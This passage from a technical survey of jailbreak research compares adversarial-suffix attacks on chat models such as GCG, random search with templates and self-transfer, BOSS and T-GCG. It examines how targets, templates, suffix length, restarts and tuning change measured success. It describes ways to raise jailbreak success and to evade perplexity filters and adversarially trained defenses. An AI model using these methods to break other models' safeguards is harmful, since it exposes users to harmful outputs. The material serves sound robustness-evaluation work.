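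Choosing a target is a legitimate part of an attack. Zou and colleagues chose "Sure, here is" after considering alternatives, and later researchers are free to choose better. A developer who wants to know how easily a model breaks can compare complete attacks without knowing which component made the difference. In that comparison, AdvPrefix with GCG is a stronger attack than default GCG, though the time spent selecting openings counts as part of the attack. Many papers make or imply the narrower claim that a new optimizer searches better than GCG's, and a comparison in which the target also changed does not support that claim.

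To test that claim, researchers need to run both optimizers with both the old and new targets, using equal compute for all four runs. They can then measure the effects of the optimizer and the target separately by changing one at a time. If an attack can't use GCG's target, researchers can still compare the optimizers by running GCG with the attack's target.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, ran part of such a design for an attack that edits the words of a request. On 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, their search succeeded 8% of the time when it scored prompts by the probability of "Sure, here is" and 59% when it scored them by the harmfulness of the full response. With the harmfulness score fixed, four searches had success rates from 5% to 59%, so the score and the search both mattered a great deal. The 8% may understate how well the fixed opening can work, because Wu and colleagues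 had tuned the search with the harmfulness score.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) tested the two components separately on a larger scale. It ran 14 optimizers on four recent models, with the same targets and a limit of $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs per run, roughly the compute of one default GCG run. GCG's average rank by the loss reached was about 4.5. PAL, a GCG variant that samples candidates slightly differently, had the best average rank, about 3. Momentum averaged 3.5, not a statistically significant improvement on GCG. GCG was therefore still among the better optimizers when the target was held fixed.

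They then kept the optimizer the same and changed one other part of the attack at a time on Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the standard opening with a response from a jailbroken copy of the same model raised the median success rate on 100 new requests by more than half. Keeping the opening but changing the form of the loss brought no consistent gain.

Researchers can compare optimizers by loss alone when the optimizers share the same target. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a correlation of 0.90 between ranking optimizers by loss and ranking them by attack success. Losses on different targets are not comparable, so the full four-run test also needs a judge, preferably one that neither attack used to choose its openings or compute its rewards.

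## Random search with templates and restarts against a single GCG run

Two attacks can also differ in the text around the suffix and in the suffix the search starts from. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, changed both. Their attack, which uses random search and no gradients, broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on all 50 AdvBench requests they tried, and they list GCG at 54%. Their ablations suggest that the 46-point gap comes from the template and the starting suffix rather than from random search being better than GCG's search.

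### How the attack works

The attack has three parts.

1. A hand-written template surrounds the request with rules about how the model should answer, including how to begin. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined it one rule at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the probability of an agreeing first word as a guide. They adapt the template to some models but never to individual requests.
2. A random search adjusts a suffix of 25 tokens. Each iteration replaces a few neighboring tokens with random ones and keeps the change only if the first token of the target response becomes more probable.
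3. The search for a hard request starts from a suffix that the attack found for an easier one. They call this self-transfer, and I-GCG uses the same idea.

The search needs only the probability of one token, so it also works on some closed models that GCG cannot attack directly. GCG's loss covers the whole opening of the response, but a single token is probably enough here because the template already specifies how the response should continue.

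GPT-4 judges the responses, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counts as a success. The attack also uses this judge to decide when to stop, a check that default GCG lacks. The high success rates do not depend on the choice of judge, since the strongest version of the attack still reached between 86% and 100% under three other judges on the ten models checked.

### The settings and the source of the GCG scores

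The paper's main results compare its attack with GCG scores cited from earlier papers, and an appendix reports a side-by-side run of the two attacks on 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The table shows both GCG baselines beside the random search.

| | Random search | Cited GCG score | GCG in the side-by-side run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Template, request and suffix | Request and suffix | Request and suffix |
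| Suffix length | 25 tokens | Unclear | Default (20 in the 2023 paper) |
| Iterations per run | Up to 10,000 | Unclear | 500 |
| Candidates per iteration | 1 | Unclear | 512 |
| Runs per request | Up to 10 | No restarts reported | No restarts reported |
| Starting suffix | From an easier request | No earlier suffix reported | No earlier suffix reported |
| Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% on AdvBench, 90% side by side | 54% | 3% |

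Random search tests only one suffix per iteration, so ten runs at the cap of 10,000 iterations test 100,000 suffixes. One default GCG run tests 256,000 in 500 iterations. Each random search test takes more compute because the template makes the prompt longer, so the two methods' compute limits are closer than their suffix counts.

Most searches also stopped far below the iteration cap. On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on one A100 GPU. With self-transfer, fewer than 10% of requests needed that many, and most needed fewer than 200, which took about a minute. On Llama-2-7B, a single run per request reached 100% success, so that score did not depend on restarts.

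The 54% comes from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites requests to another. Its appendix gives the score for 50 AdvBench requests and lists 5,120 queries per success. If a query is one tested candidate, that is ten steps with a batch of 512, or 2% of a default run. But the count may mean something else, so the settings behind the 54% are uncertain.

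The same paper contains a much lower GCG score for the same model. In the main experiment, Chao and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with a batch of 512 on the JailbreakBench requests, and it succeeded on 2% of them. Their judge was Llama Guard, which had missed 47% of the jailbreaks that people identified in a separate check. That error rate could roughly halve a score, but it could not by itself reduce 54% to 2%.

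Andriushchenko and colleagues cite GCG scores from *HarmBench* (2024) of 30% on Llama-2-13B and 38% on Llama-2-70B, and note that these were measured on different requests with a different judge. Their own attack scored 100% on both models, but the gaps of 70 and 62 points do not come from running the attacks under the same conditions.

### Separating the template, the search and the starting suffix

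Andriushchenko and colleagues also report success rates with parts of the attack removed. The table gives those rates in percent, as scored by the GPT-4 judge. R2D2 is a model that HarmBench's developers trained specifically to resist GCG. A dash means the paper reports no such run.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 50 | 100 |
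| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 70 | 100 | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 98 | 100 | – |
| R2D2, main template | 8 | – | 12 |
| R2D2, template with an example answer | 90 | 100 | – |

On Llama-2-7B, the informed start accounts for half of the random search's successes. Without it, the search scores 50% with the template (48% in the paper's text) and loses its lead over GCG, whose cited score is 54% without a template. The gap between 50% and 54% is two requests out of 50.

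The template alone scores zero on Llama-2 and Llama-3, but it may still make refusals easier for an optimized suffix to overcome. The choice of template did affect results on Llama-2-7B, where a different template with the same search and self-transfer reached 76% instead of 100%. Under a rule that looks for refusal phrases, the gap was much wider, at 16% against 90%.

The template's effect is clearest on R2D2, where GCG scores 6% in HarmBench's tests and the random search does little better with the main template. Switching to a template that contains an example of a harmful answer raises the success rate from 8% to 90% before any search begins. R2D2 was trained on prompts in GCG's format, a request followed by a suffix, so an attack in another format avoids much of what the model learned to refuse.

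For Llama-3-8B, the template and random search together reach 100% attack success, while the template alone reaches zero. The paper does not report random search without the template, so its results cannot separate the effect of the template from that of the search.

Andriushchenko and colleagues set out to show that leading models were vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. A 100% success rate is strong evidence for that, however weak the GCG baseline is. They also infer that gradients are unnecessary for finding effective suffixes, which their results do show, at least when the search has a good template. But the results don't show that random search would beat GCG if both had the same template and starting suffix.

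### The 3% baseline

The side-by-side run gives a much larger gap on Llama-2-7B, 90% for random search against 3% for GCG. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports the same scores, and the random-search paper's three authors all worked on that benchmark too. The two papers probably describe one experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

On Vicuna-13B, the random search scored 89% and GCG 80%. With 100 requests each, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. A popular hand-written template scored 90% on Vicuna with no search, so a high score on that model is weak evidence that an optimizer is effective. The same template scored zero on Llama-2.

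*JailbreakBench* also lists how many queries each attack used. On Llama-2, GCG used 256,000 per request and the random search averaged 25. The random search figure leaves out the queries spent refining the template and finding the starting suffix, so the roughly 10,000-fold difference overstates its efficiency. The omitted work may be small once it is spread over many requests. One full search of 10,000 iterations, spread over 100 requests, would add 100 queries to each. As with I-GCG, the starting suffix matters more for the information it carries than for the compute spent finding it.

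### Ten models with one system prompt

In the n-gram perplexity study, Boreiko and colleagues compared five attacks under more uniform conditions. They used 300 HarmBench requests and ten models, gave every model the safety-oriented system prompt written for Llama-2, and scored all responses with the HarmBench judge. They measured compute in FLOPs, including the compute used by any auxiliary models in an attack.

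They ran GCG using HarmBench's implementation and the original settings, with one suffix per request. Their version of random search, which they call PRS, used 25 tokens and up to 100,000 iterations. The other three attacks, PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST, were newer than GCG. AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreak prompts, and BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time by keeping the most promising candidates.

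The study's main purpose was to test these attacks against a filter for unnatural text. The filter uses counts of neighboring word pairs from a large collection of ordinary writing, and rejects a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens is too improbable. Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. All scores are percentages, and the last column gives success rates for attacks adapted to the filter.

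| Attack | Average over ten models | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average when adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 82 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 36 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 1 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Default GCG beat three newer attacks on average. If a paper reports that one of them beat GCG by a large margin, it may have used easier models, another judge or a weaker GCG run. However, GCG's lead over AutoDAN depends on which models are tested. GCG averaged 18% on the six Llama models and AutoDAN under 3%, but on the other four models AutoDAN averaged 53% and GCG 44%. GCG's worst result was 1% on Llama-3.2-1B, where all four other attacks did better.

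GCG also scored lower than PRS on every model, by 61 points on average. Both attacks were tested with the same system prompt, requests and judge, so differences in those can't explain the gap. But PRS had more help, with the hand-written template and a suffix prepared in advance. Boreiko and colleagues also had the judge check PRS suffixes from up to ten points in a run, and describe no such step for GCG. Those extra tries can only raise the PRS score, as with AmpleGCG's saved suffixes.

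More compute does not seem to explain the result. On the first 50 requests, PRS used a median of $3.4\times10^{16}$ FLOPs per request against Llama-2-7B, about a tenth of the $3.6\times10^{17}$ estimated earlier for a full default GCG run with a 100-token prompt. Boreiko and colleagues note that their count leaves out the work of producing the ready-made templates and suffixes. By the same measure, looking up a working jailbreak in a published list would count as zero FLOPs. They argue that developers are likely to block such material in newer models, which would limit how long the attack stays useful.

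PRS did worst on Gemma-7B, at 46%, although it had scored 100% on that model in the original paper. Gemma often produced the target token and then refused, but only with the safety-oriented system prompt. PRS optimizes only for that first token, so its loss is no lower for a suffix that also prevents the later refusal.

Ordinary GCG's score of zero behind LatentBreak's perplexity filter shows that the filter stops an attack that ignores it, but an adapted GCG might do much better. When Boreiko and colleagues limited GCG's shortlists to replacements that would pass their own filter, its average success rate fell by only four points, and it still beat the three newer attacks, which produce more natural text by design. LatentBreak used a different filter, based on a language model. PRS adapted to a filter of that kind still scored 62% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 90% without a filter.

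The study's GCG score of 36% for Llama-2-7B is also far above the 3% in the side-by-side run. Both runs used 500 steps, a batch of 512 and a safety system prompt, but the requests and judges differed. Boreiko and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with human labels for 2,000 responses. The HarmBench judge missed 18% of real successes and wrongly accepted 4% of failures. JailbreakBench's judge missed 42% of successes and wrongly accepted 3% of failures.

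If those error rates apply to this case, a measured 36% implies a true success rate $x$ of about 41%, because

$$0.82x + 0.04(1-x) = 0.36.$$

The success rate under JailbreakBench's judge would then be about $0.58\times0.41 + 0.03\times0.59 = 26\%$, so the stricter judge accounts for about 10 of the 33 points. Harder requests or differences in the code must account for most of the rest, unless the judges make very different errors on GCG's responses. A new attack's lead over GCG on Llama-2-7B would be 33 points larger with the 3% baseline than with the 36% one.

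### GCG with a template or an informed start

Neither Andriushchenko et al. nor Boreiko et al. gave GCG the template and starting suffixes that the random search had, and a brief literature search found no other paper that did. The size of GCG's disadvantage is therefore unknown, but several experiments tested one kind of help at a time.

Starting from an earlier suffix helped GCG in Jia and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found a similar effect for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. GCG's success rate was 6% whether the search started from the usual row of punctuation marks, a random string or repetitions of the target phrase, and 16% when it started from a suffix that had worked on another example. With about 50 examples, that is only five more successes, so the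 size of the gain is uncertain.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a harmless test in which the attacker tries to make a model say a forbidden word. On models trained to resist this, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a hand-written starting suffix to succeed easily. The defenses would have looked stronger if the test had used only GCG's default settings.

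The closest evidence about templates comes from Yang and colleagues, who got a gain by telling the model how to begin its response. The template in the random-search attack includes a similar instruction among many others, so GCG would probably benefit from that template too. The gains from a template and an informed start may overlap, as the gains from I-GCG's parts did.

Other comparisons have the same imbalance. *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (2024) introduces an attack with its own question template and compares it with GCG and I-GCG. The baselines ran with the batch sizes and step counts from their original papers, but without the template. In a later test, the new attack also started from suffixes saved from the earlier test.

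The missing comparison, a GCG run that starts from the random-search attack's template and suffixes, would be fairly easy to do because Andriushchenko and colleagues released their code, logs and successful prompts. If GCG also reached a success rate of about 100% on Llama-2-7B, researchers would have to compare the two searches by the compute each one needed instead.

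## Longer runs, longer suffixes and several starts

Unlike the random search attack, default GCG gets only one run per request. GCG could run for longer, use a longer suffix or start again, but each option takes more compute. For instance, if a 100-token prompt includes a 20-token suffix, extending the suffix to 100 tokens makes every candidate prompt 180 tokens long, so each step takes 80% more compute.

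### More steps

GCG makes most of its progress early. In the 2023 experiment on exact strings, it quickly reached a low loss on Vicuna-7B and then improved only gradually. In another 2023 run, which optimized one suffix on four models together, the loss fell steeply in the first half and then levelled off. The suffix's success rate on models not used in the search rose in the first half and fell in the second, so 500 steps can be too many for transfer. The 2023 paper suggests that the rate fell because the later steps overfitted the suffix to the four models.

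Extra steps can still help against the model used in the search. In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) introduced JailTrickBench, a benchmark that measures how an attack's settings affect its success. They ran GCG on 50 AdvBench requests with five different step limits and counted successes in two ways. The first counts any response without a refusal phrase, and the second counts any response that GPT-4 rates at least 5 on a scale of 1 to 10.

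| Steps | No refusal phrase (%) | GPT-4 judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 | 4 |
| 300 | 10 | 8 |
| 450 | 26 | 18 |
| 600 | 36 | 30 |
| 750 | 38 | 26 |

Both scores rise by at least ten points between 450 and 600 steps, so a limit of 500 probably stopped some searches that would soon have succeeded. The fall from 30% to 26% at the end is a difference of only two requests, and it doesn't show where GCG would level off at its default batch size. Xu and colleagues reduced the batch to 64 in their main experiments to save memory, and if they did the same here, even 750 steps took only a fifth of the compute of a default run.

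Their program also ends a run as soon as a response contains no refusal phrase. Each additional step therefore gives the attack another chance to get such a response, as well as optimizing the suffix further, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers a much wider range of models and finds that GCG's success rate rises smoothly with compute. It plots the log-odds of success against the logarithm of compute. A line with a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the compute doubles the odds of success. That would raise a success rate of 50% to 67% but a rate of 2% only to 4%, so an attack that almost always fails would need many doublings to become effective.

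Most of these experiments attacked models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The attack succeeds when the model assigns the wrong label, and the loss measures the probability of that label, so a low loss almost guarantees success. This isn't true of jailbreaks, where success may level off while the loss keeps falling. The spam attacks were also short. GCG succeeded about half the time with one millionth of the model's pretraining compute, and a default run uses nearly thirty times that amount.

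In other experiments, running GCG for far more than 500 steps helped little. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* introduces Checkpoint-GCG, which builds up to an attack on a finished model by first attacking copies saved during its defensive training. The paper also ran standard GCG for as many steps on each example as Checkpoint-GCG had needed. The extra steps did not raise standard GCG's success rate, and it failed on most examples, even though some got thousands of steps. Checkpoint-GCG had found working suffixes, so the standard search must have been unable to reach suffixes that existed. These models were trained to resist prompt injection, and GCG may get stuck less often on ordinary chat models.

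GCG never succeeded against the defense in *Snare*, even with 4,000 steps. For undefended models, the best evidence that searches get stuck is the I-GCG comparison on Llama-2, where most of GCG's running time probably went to runs that had stopped making progress.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that penalizes an attack in proportion to the square of the number of steps it uses. GCG loses between 7.0 and 8.7 points on three model families because it always uses its full budget, although the best suffix often appears early. The penalty is a reasonable way to reward early success, but it is based on the number of steps rather than the compute used.

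### Longer suffixes

A longer suffix allows many more combinations of tokens, but GCG searches them less thoroughly. A batch that covers a tenth of the shortlisted swaps for a 20-token suffix covers only a fiftieth for a 100-token suffix. Over 500 steps, each position changes about 25 times on average in the shorter suffix and five times in the longer one.

JailTrickBench nevertheless reports a very large gain from longer suffixes. The table gives GCG's success rates, in percent, for suffixes of 10 to 100 tokens.

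| Suffix tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 6 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 30 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-4 judge | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 60 | 54 | 70 | 64 |

Extending GCG's suffix from 20 tokens to 100 raises its success rate by 62 percentage points, as scored by the GPT-4 judge. Many papers on new attacks report smaller margins over GCG. If the result holds more widely, then when a paper gives its own attack a long prompt and GCG 20 tokens, most of the margin could come from the difference in length.

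There are reasons to doubt that the effect is usually so large. Two thirds of the gain comes between 60 and 70 tokens, where the score jumps from 18% to 60%. A gradual increase in the suffix's capacity would not obviously cause such a jump, so some other setting may have changed. The gap between the two scoring rules also grows to 28 points at 100 tokens, so many responses at that length avoid refusal phrases without giving a harmful answer.

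The two JailTrickBench experiments also gave different results near GCG's default settings. GCG scored 2% under both rules with a 20-token suffix, but 18% to 36% when the step limit was 450 or 600 in the other experiment. Xu and colleagues do not say which model GCG attacked in either experiment, so the difference may be due to the model. In their main results, with 20 tokens and 500 steps, GCG scored 2% on Llama-2-7B and 14% on Vicuna-13B under the GPT-4 judge, and 8% and 92% under the refusal-phrase rule. The trend within each table is therefore more informative than a comparison between tables.

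Andriushchenko and colleagues found that longer suffixes can lower the attack's success rate. They varied the suffix length in their random search on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 iterations per run, and got the best results with 25 tokens. The 60-token suffix had the lowest success rate, although other lengths did worse at making the first target token probable. With very long suffixes, the model often produced that token and then answered an unrelated request. The short runs may also have put long suffixes at a disadvantage, since each of their tokens had fewer chances to change.

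The 2023 paper found a similar problem in transfer attacks. Joining three GCG suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2% and on PaLM-2 from 36.1% to 14.4%. With the joined suffixes, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the request and asked for clarification.

The distraction may come from the random-looking text that these searches produce. The attack in *LARGO* (2025) produces fluent suffixes, and its success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300, with no loss of coherence. The best length for one attack is therefore a poor guide to the best length for another. The best length can also depend on the target response. With AdvPrefix, a 40-token suffix helped GCG on Gemma-2 only after the opening of that response had changed.

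Suffix length matters in tests of defenses too. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained five models to resist GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with GCG suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. On all five, the success rate had a correlation of more than 0.7 with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the attacking suffix and $M_{\text{train}}$ the length used in training. By this formula, a defender can match a fourfold increase in attack length by doubling the training length. A defender who trains and tests only with 20-token suffixes will probably overestimate the protection against longer ones. The correlation does not isolate the effect of attack length, however, because training length varied as well and accounts for more of the variation in the ratio.

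### Why a single-run average cannot predict the effect of restarts

A restart helps when the first run failed through bad luck, but does little when GCG almost never succeeds on the request. The average success rate of a single run does not distinguish these cases.

Suppose GCG breaks 46% of requests in one run. Every request might have the same 46% chance of success, or half might have a 90% chance and the other half a 2% chance, which also averages 46%. The table shows the expected percentage of requests broken at least once.

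| Runs per request | All requests at 46% | Half at 90%, half at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 95.4 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 99.8 | 59.1 |

If a new attack scores 90%, ten runs of GCG would beat it in the first case and trail it by 31 points in the second. Readers can't tell which case applies if a paper reports only GCG's single-run average.

In general, if each run on request $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$, the expected success rate after $K$ runs on $n$ requests is

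$$\text{ASR}_K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^K.$$

For a given average success probability, restarts add the most when all requests have the same probability, so the calculation with equal probabilities gives an upper limit on what they could add. They add nothing when every request either always succeeds or always fails.

Rerunning only the failures can show whether some requests are much harder than others. In the example, 54 of 100 requests fail on the first run. A second run would succeed on about 25 of them if all requests are equally difficult, but on only five or six if half are very hard. The rerun takes about half as much compute as the original experiment.

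The spread between repeated experiments gives similar information. With 100 requests, the standard deviation of the overall success rate across sets of runs would be 5.0 points in the equal case and 2.3 in the other. A small spread can mean that the same requests fail every time and that restarts would add little.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* ran GCG ten times on each request but reports averages and standard deviations, not how many requests succeeded at least once. On 100 coding requests, GCG's success rate on Llama-3.2-1B averaged 63.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs. If all the requests were equally difficult, the standard deviation would be 4.8 points, so the lower figure may mean that they differ in difficulty. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so this evidence is too weak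 to predict how much restarts would raise the success rate.

### Ten short runs instead of one long run

BOSS, a method by Xiao and colleagues, searches for a universal suffix from several starts and divides GCG's usual 500 steps among them.

1. It runs GCG ten times for 30 steps each. All ten runs begin with the same suffix and differ only in their random choice of candidates.
2. It selects four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for another 50 steps.
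3. It chooses one suffix from the ten short runs and the four continuations.

BOSS makes both choices with the selection rule described earlier, which uses more than the average loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the success rate on 200 HarmBench requests from 43.7% to 78.7%. Each suffix it returns has had at most 80 steps of optimization, so most of the 500 steps in an ordinary run contributed little in this experiment.

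The method changes both the number of starts and the selection rule. Xiao and colleagues tested partial versions that use the new rule for one of the two choices and the average loss for the other. They applied all versions to GCG, I-GCG and Yang and colleagues' method from *Guiding not Forcing*. The table gives percentage success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three seeds.

| Base method | One run of 500 steps | New rule for continuations only | New rule for final suffix only | New rule for both |
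|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7 | 55.0 | 65.2 | 78.7 |
| I-GCG | 29.8 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 66.8 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 64.3 | 76.8 | 62.8 | 82.7 |

The table lacks a version with several starts that uses the average loss for both choices, which would measure the effect of the starts alone. A rough estimate is possible if the two uses of the rule make independent contributions that add up. For GCG, the missing score would then be

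$$55.0 + 65.2 - 78.7 = 41.5\%.$$

This is slightly below the 43.7% from one long run. The same calculation gives 42.0% for I-GCG, 12 points more than one run, and 56.9% for Yang and colleagues' method, 7 points less. On the seven models used to test transfer, the implied gain from several starts averages one or two points for each method. If the two uses of the rule reinforce each other, the true effect of several starts is larger than these estimates.

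Several starts most likely help mainly by giving a good selection rule more suffixes to choose from. GCG suffixes vary widely in strength, as *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found with 1,200 suffixes from default runs. But a default run also produces 500 suffixes, one per step, and the new rule could choose among them. Xiao and colleagues do not report testing this, so it is unclear how much of the 35-point gain requires new starts.

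One experiment varied the number of starts while keeping the total at 500 steps. Average transfer success was higher with several starts than with one, and often highest with about ten. This supports using several starts, but more starts also produced more suffixes to select from. The choice of ten starts drew on results from the same seven models used to test transfer, so the transfer results may be slightly too favorable.

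The paper's running times are also a reason for caution. BOSS took 195 minutes with GCG as its base method, while the ordinary GCG run took 471, although both made 500 updates with the same batch size. Xiao and colleagues attribute the saving to the staged search, but rearranging the same number of updates should not halve the time. The two programs may have differed in another way, such as the number of training requests they evaluated at each step. Ordinary GCG did not have less computing time than BOSS, but the unexplained difference makes it harder to attribute the gain to the new search.

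I-GCG is also a questionable baseline in this study, since it scored 14 points below plain GCG on Llama-2. With suffixes optimized on Yi-1.5-9B instead, I-GCG scored 23.5% and GCG 70.5%. BOSS raised I-GCG to 78.5% on that model, but much of this 55-point gain may come from repairing a poor baseline. The Yi table also carries a note that its standard deviations "are placeholders and should be filled manually". The averages may be correct, but these standard deviations are not evidence that the gains exceed chance. The Llama-2 table has no such note.

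### Accepting worse suffixes

A search can also try to escape a poor region without starting again. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* tests this with T-GCG, which borrows from simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution in the hope of reaching a better one later. T-GCG adds randomness to the shortlist and to the choice of the next suffix. It selects candidate $b$ with a probability proportional to

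$$\exp(-\Delta_b/T),$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the candidate's loss minus the lowest loss in the batch. The temperature $T$ is a constant $\alpha$ times the loss, so the choice becomes less random as the loss falls.

The experiments used 200 steps and a batch size of 100, which is about 8% of the compute of a default run. The table gives average success rates on AdvBench for Llama-3.2-1B, with standard deviations over ten runs.

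| Search | No refusal phrase (%) | GPT-4o judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7 ± 5.1 | 39.9 ± 3.2 |
| T-GCG, $\alpha=0.005$ | 73.6 ± 4.8 | 37.8 ± 5.3 |
| T-GCG, $\alpha=0.01$ | 66.9 ± 3.6 | 31.8 ± 3.8 |

At the lower temperature, T-GCG gains five points under the refusal-phrase rule but loses two under the stricter GPT-4o judge, which is within the expected variation. At the higher temperature, it does worse under both, and the eight-point loss under the GPT-4o judge is too large to be due to chance.

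These results are weak evidence about whether GCG gets stuck, because T-GCG rarely makes a large move to a higher loss. With a loss of 2 and $\alpha=0.005$, the temperature is 0.01, so a candidate with a loss 0.05 above the best in the batch is less than 1% as likely to be chosen as the best one. Plain GCG can move to a higher loss too, so T-GCG differs from it less than the description of T-GCG suggests. A run of 200 steps may also end before getting stuck becomes the main problem.

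## Claudini and the tuning of GCG and its successors under one compute budget

Papers that propose changes to GCG use different models, requests, judges and amounts of compute, so their margins over GCG are hard to compare. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave 33 attacks the same task and number of FLOPs. They ran the attacks at default settings, then tuned GCG and 24 of the others automatically. This comparison is the most direct test so far of how much GCG's 2023 settings contribute to its low scores.

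### One task for 33 attacks

The attacks date from 2019 to 2026. Twenty-one search over tokens directly, as GCG does. Another eight optimize continuous values, and four use no gradients. Each had to find a 15-token suffix that made a model output ten tokens chosen at random. The prompt contained no harmful request, so the model had nothing to refuse.

The score is the loss on the ten target tokens, averaged over the tokens instead of summed:

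$$\bar{\mathcal{L}} = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\log p(x^\star_i \mid \text{suffix},\, x^\star_{1:i-1}).$$

The typical probability of a target token is then $e^{-\bar{\mathcal{L}}}$. A score of 4.43 corresponds to about 1.2% per token, 3.26 to 3.8%, and 2.51 to 8.1%. A model that gave every token the same probability would score 10.3 with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 11.9 with 150,000.

Nine of the 33 attacks contain parts designed for jailbreaking. Panfilov and colleagues removed most of them, including judges, refusal-suppressing losses, hand-written templates and prepared starting suffixes. They kept two that they considered central to their attacks, including the extra loss in AttnGCG that steers the model's attention towards the suffix. They also gave every attack the same suffix length. These choices remove many of the differences that complicated earlier comparisons, so the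 attacks differ mainly in their optimizers.

*Claudini* names some methods differently from the original papers. It uses I-GCG for the combination of LSGM and LILA, the two gradient corrections of Li, Guo and colleagues, and MC-GCG for the method that Jia and colleagues named I-GCG. With a random target and a random starting suffix, only the multi-token update in MC-GCG can still affect the results.

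### What the budget buys

Each attack had $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run. GCG's defaults in this experiment were 512 candidates per step, a top-k of 256 and one replaced token per candidate, as in the 2023 paper. A prompt made up of 15 suffix tokens and ten target tokens has a length of 25. By the formula used earlier, one GCG step on a model with 7 billion parameters then takes

$$7\times10^{9} \times 25 \times (2\times512 + 6) \approx 1.8\times10^{14}\ \text{FLOPs},$$

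so the budget buys about 555 steps. If the chat format adds another 20 tokens, the number falls to about 310.

A default GCG run on a typical jailbreak prompt takes more than three times as many FLOPs as this budget allows, because the prompt is longer. But the budget still gives default GCG close to its usual 500 steps here, so its score fairly represents what the 2023 settings achieve on this task.

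The same budget allows nearly 2,000 steps on Gemma-2-2B, which is much smaller. GCG reached a loss of 1.78 on that model and 7.62 on Qwen2.5-7B. The models differ in other ways, but the longer search probably contributed to the lower loss.

### The ranking at default settings

Default GCG averaged 4.43 over five models and ranked eighth in a table of 33 rows. (LSGM and LILA have three rows, one for each and one for the two together, and two of the continuous attacks have none.) LSGM alone had the best score, 3.23, followed by TAO-Attack with 3.26 and LSGM with LILA at 3.43. AttnGCG, MAC, MC-GCG and Probe Sampling, a method for speeding up GCG, ranked between those three and GCG.

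Several attacks designed as improvements on GCG did worse than GCG. T-GCG, the variant that sometimes accepts worse candidates, scored 9.95, and Faster-GCG scored about 10.8. GCG++, from the paper that introduced PAL, scored 6.83. A version of PAL had the best average rank in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, so two benchmarks that both fix the target and the compute can still produce conflicting results for closely related methods. The conflict may come from implementation details or the kind of target.

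A single difficult model can also determine a method's rank. Mask-GCG, which learns which suffix positions matter, averaged 5.62 across five models, over a point worse than GCG. The whole deficit comes from one model, where Mask-GCG scored 12.34 and GCG scored 5.04. On the other four, Mask-GCG did slightly better, averaging 3.9 against GCG's 4.3.

### What tuning changed

Panfilov and colleagues tuned each of the 25 methods on one model using Optuna, a program that searches for good settings by trying many combinations. Each method got 100 trials. They then tested the 12 best tuned configurations on new random targets and on all five models.

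The paper does not report the values Optuna chose for GCG. Optuna plausibly chose a smaller batch, since Li, Guo and colleagues lost little performance when they cut GCG's batch from 512 to 20 on Llama-2. With 64 candidates per step, the same budget would allow about 4,300 steps. Tuning could not have lengthened the suffix, because the experiment fixed it at 15 tokens.

The table gives average losses for GCG and six successors. The last two columns give the tuned scores for Qwen2.5-7B alone and averaged over the other four models.

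| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned, Qwen2.5-7B | Tuned, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSGM and LILA | 3.43 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 2.6 |
| MAC (momentum) | 3.85 | 2.74 | 4.36 | 2.3 |
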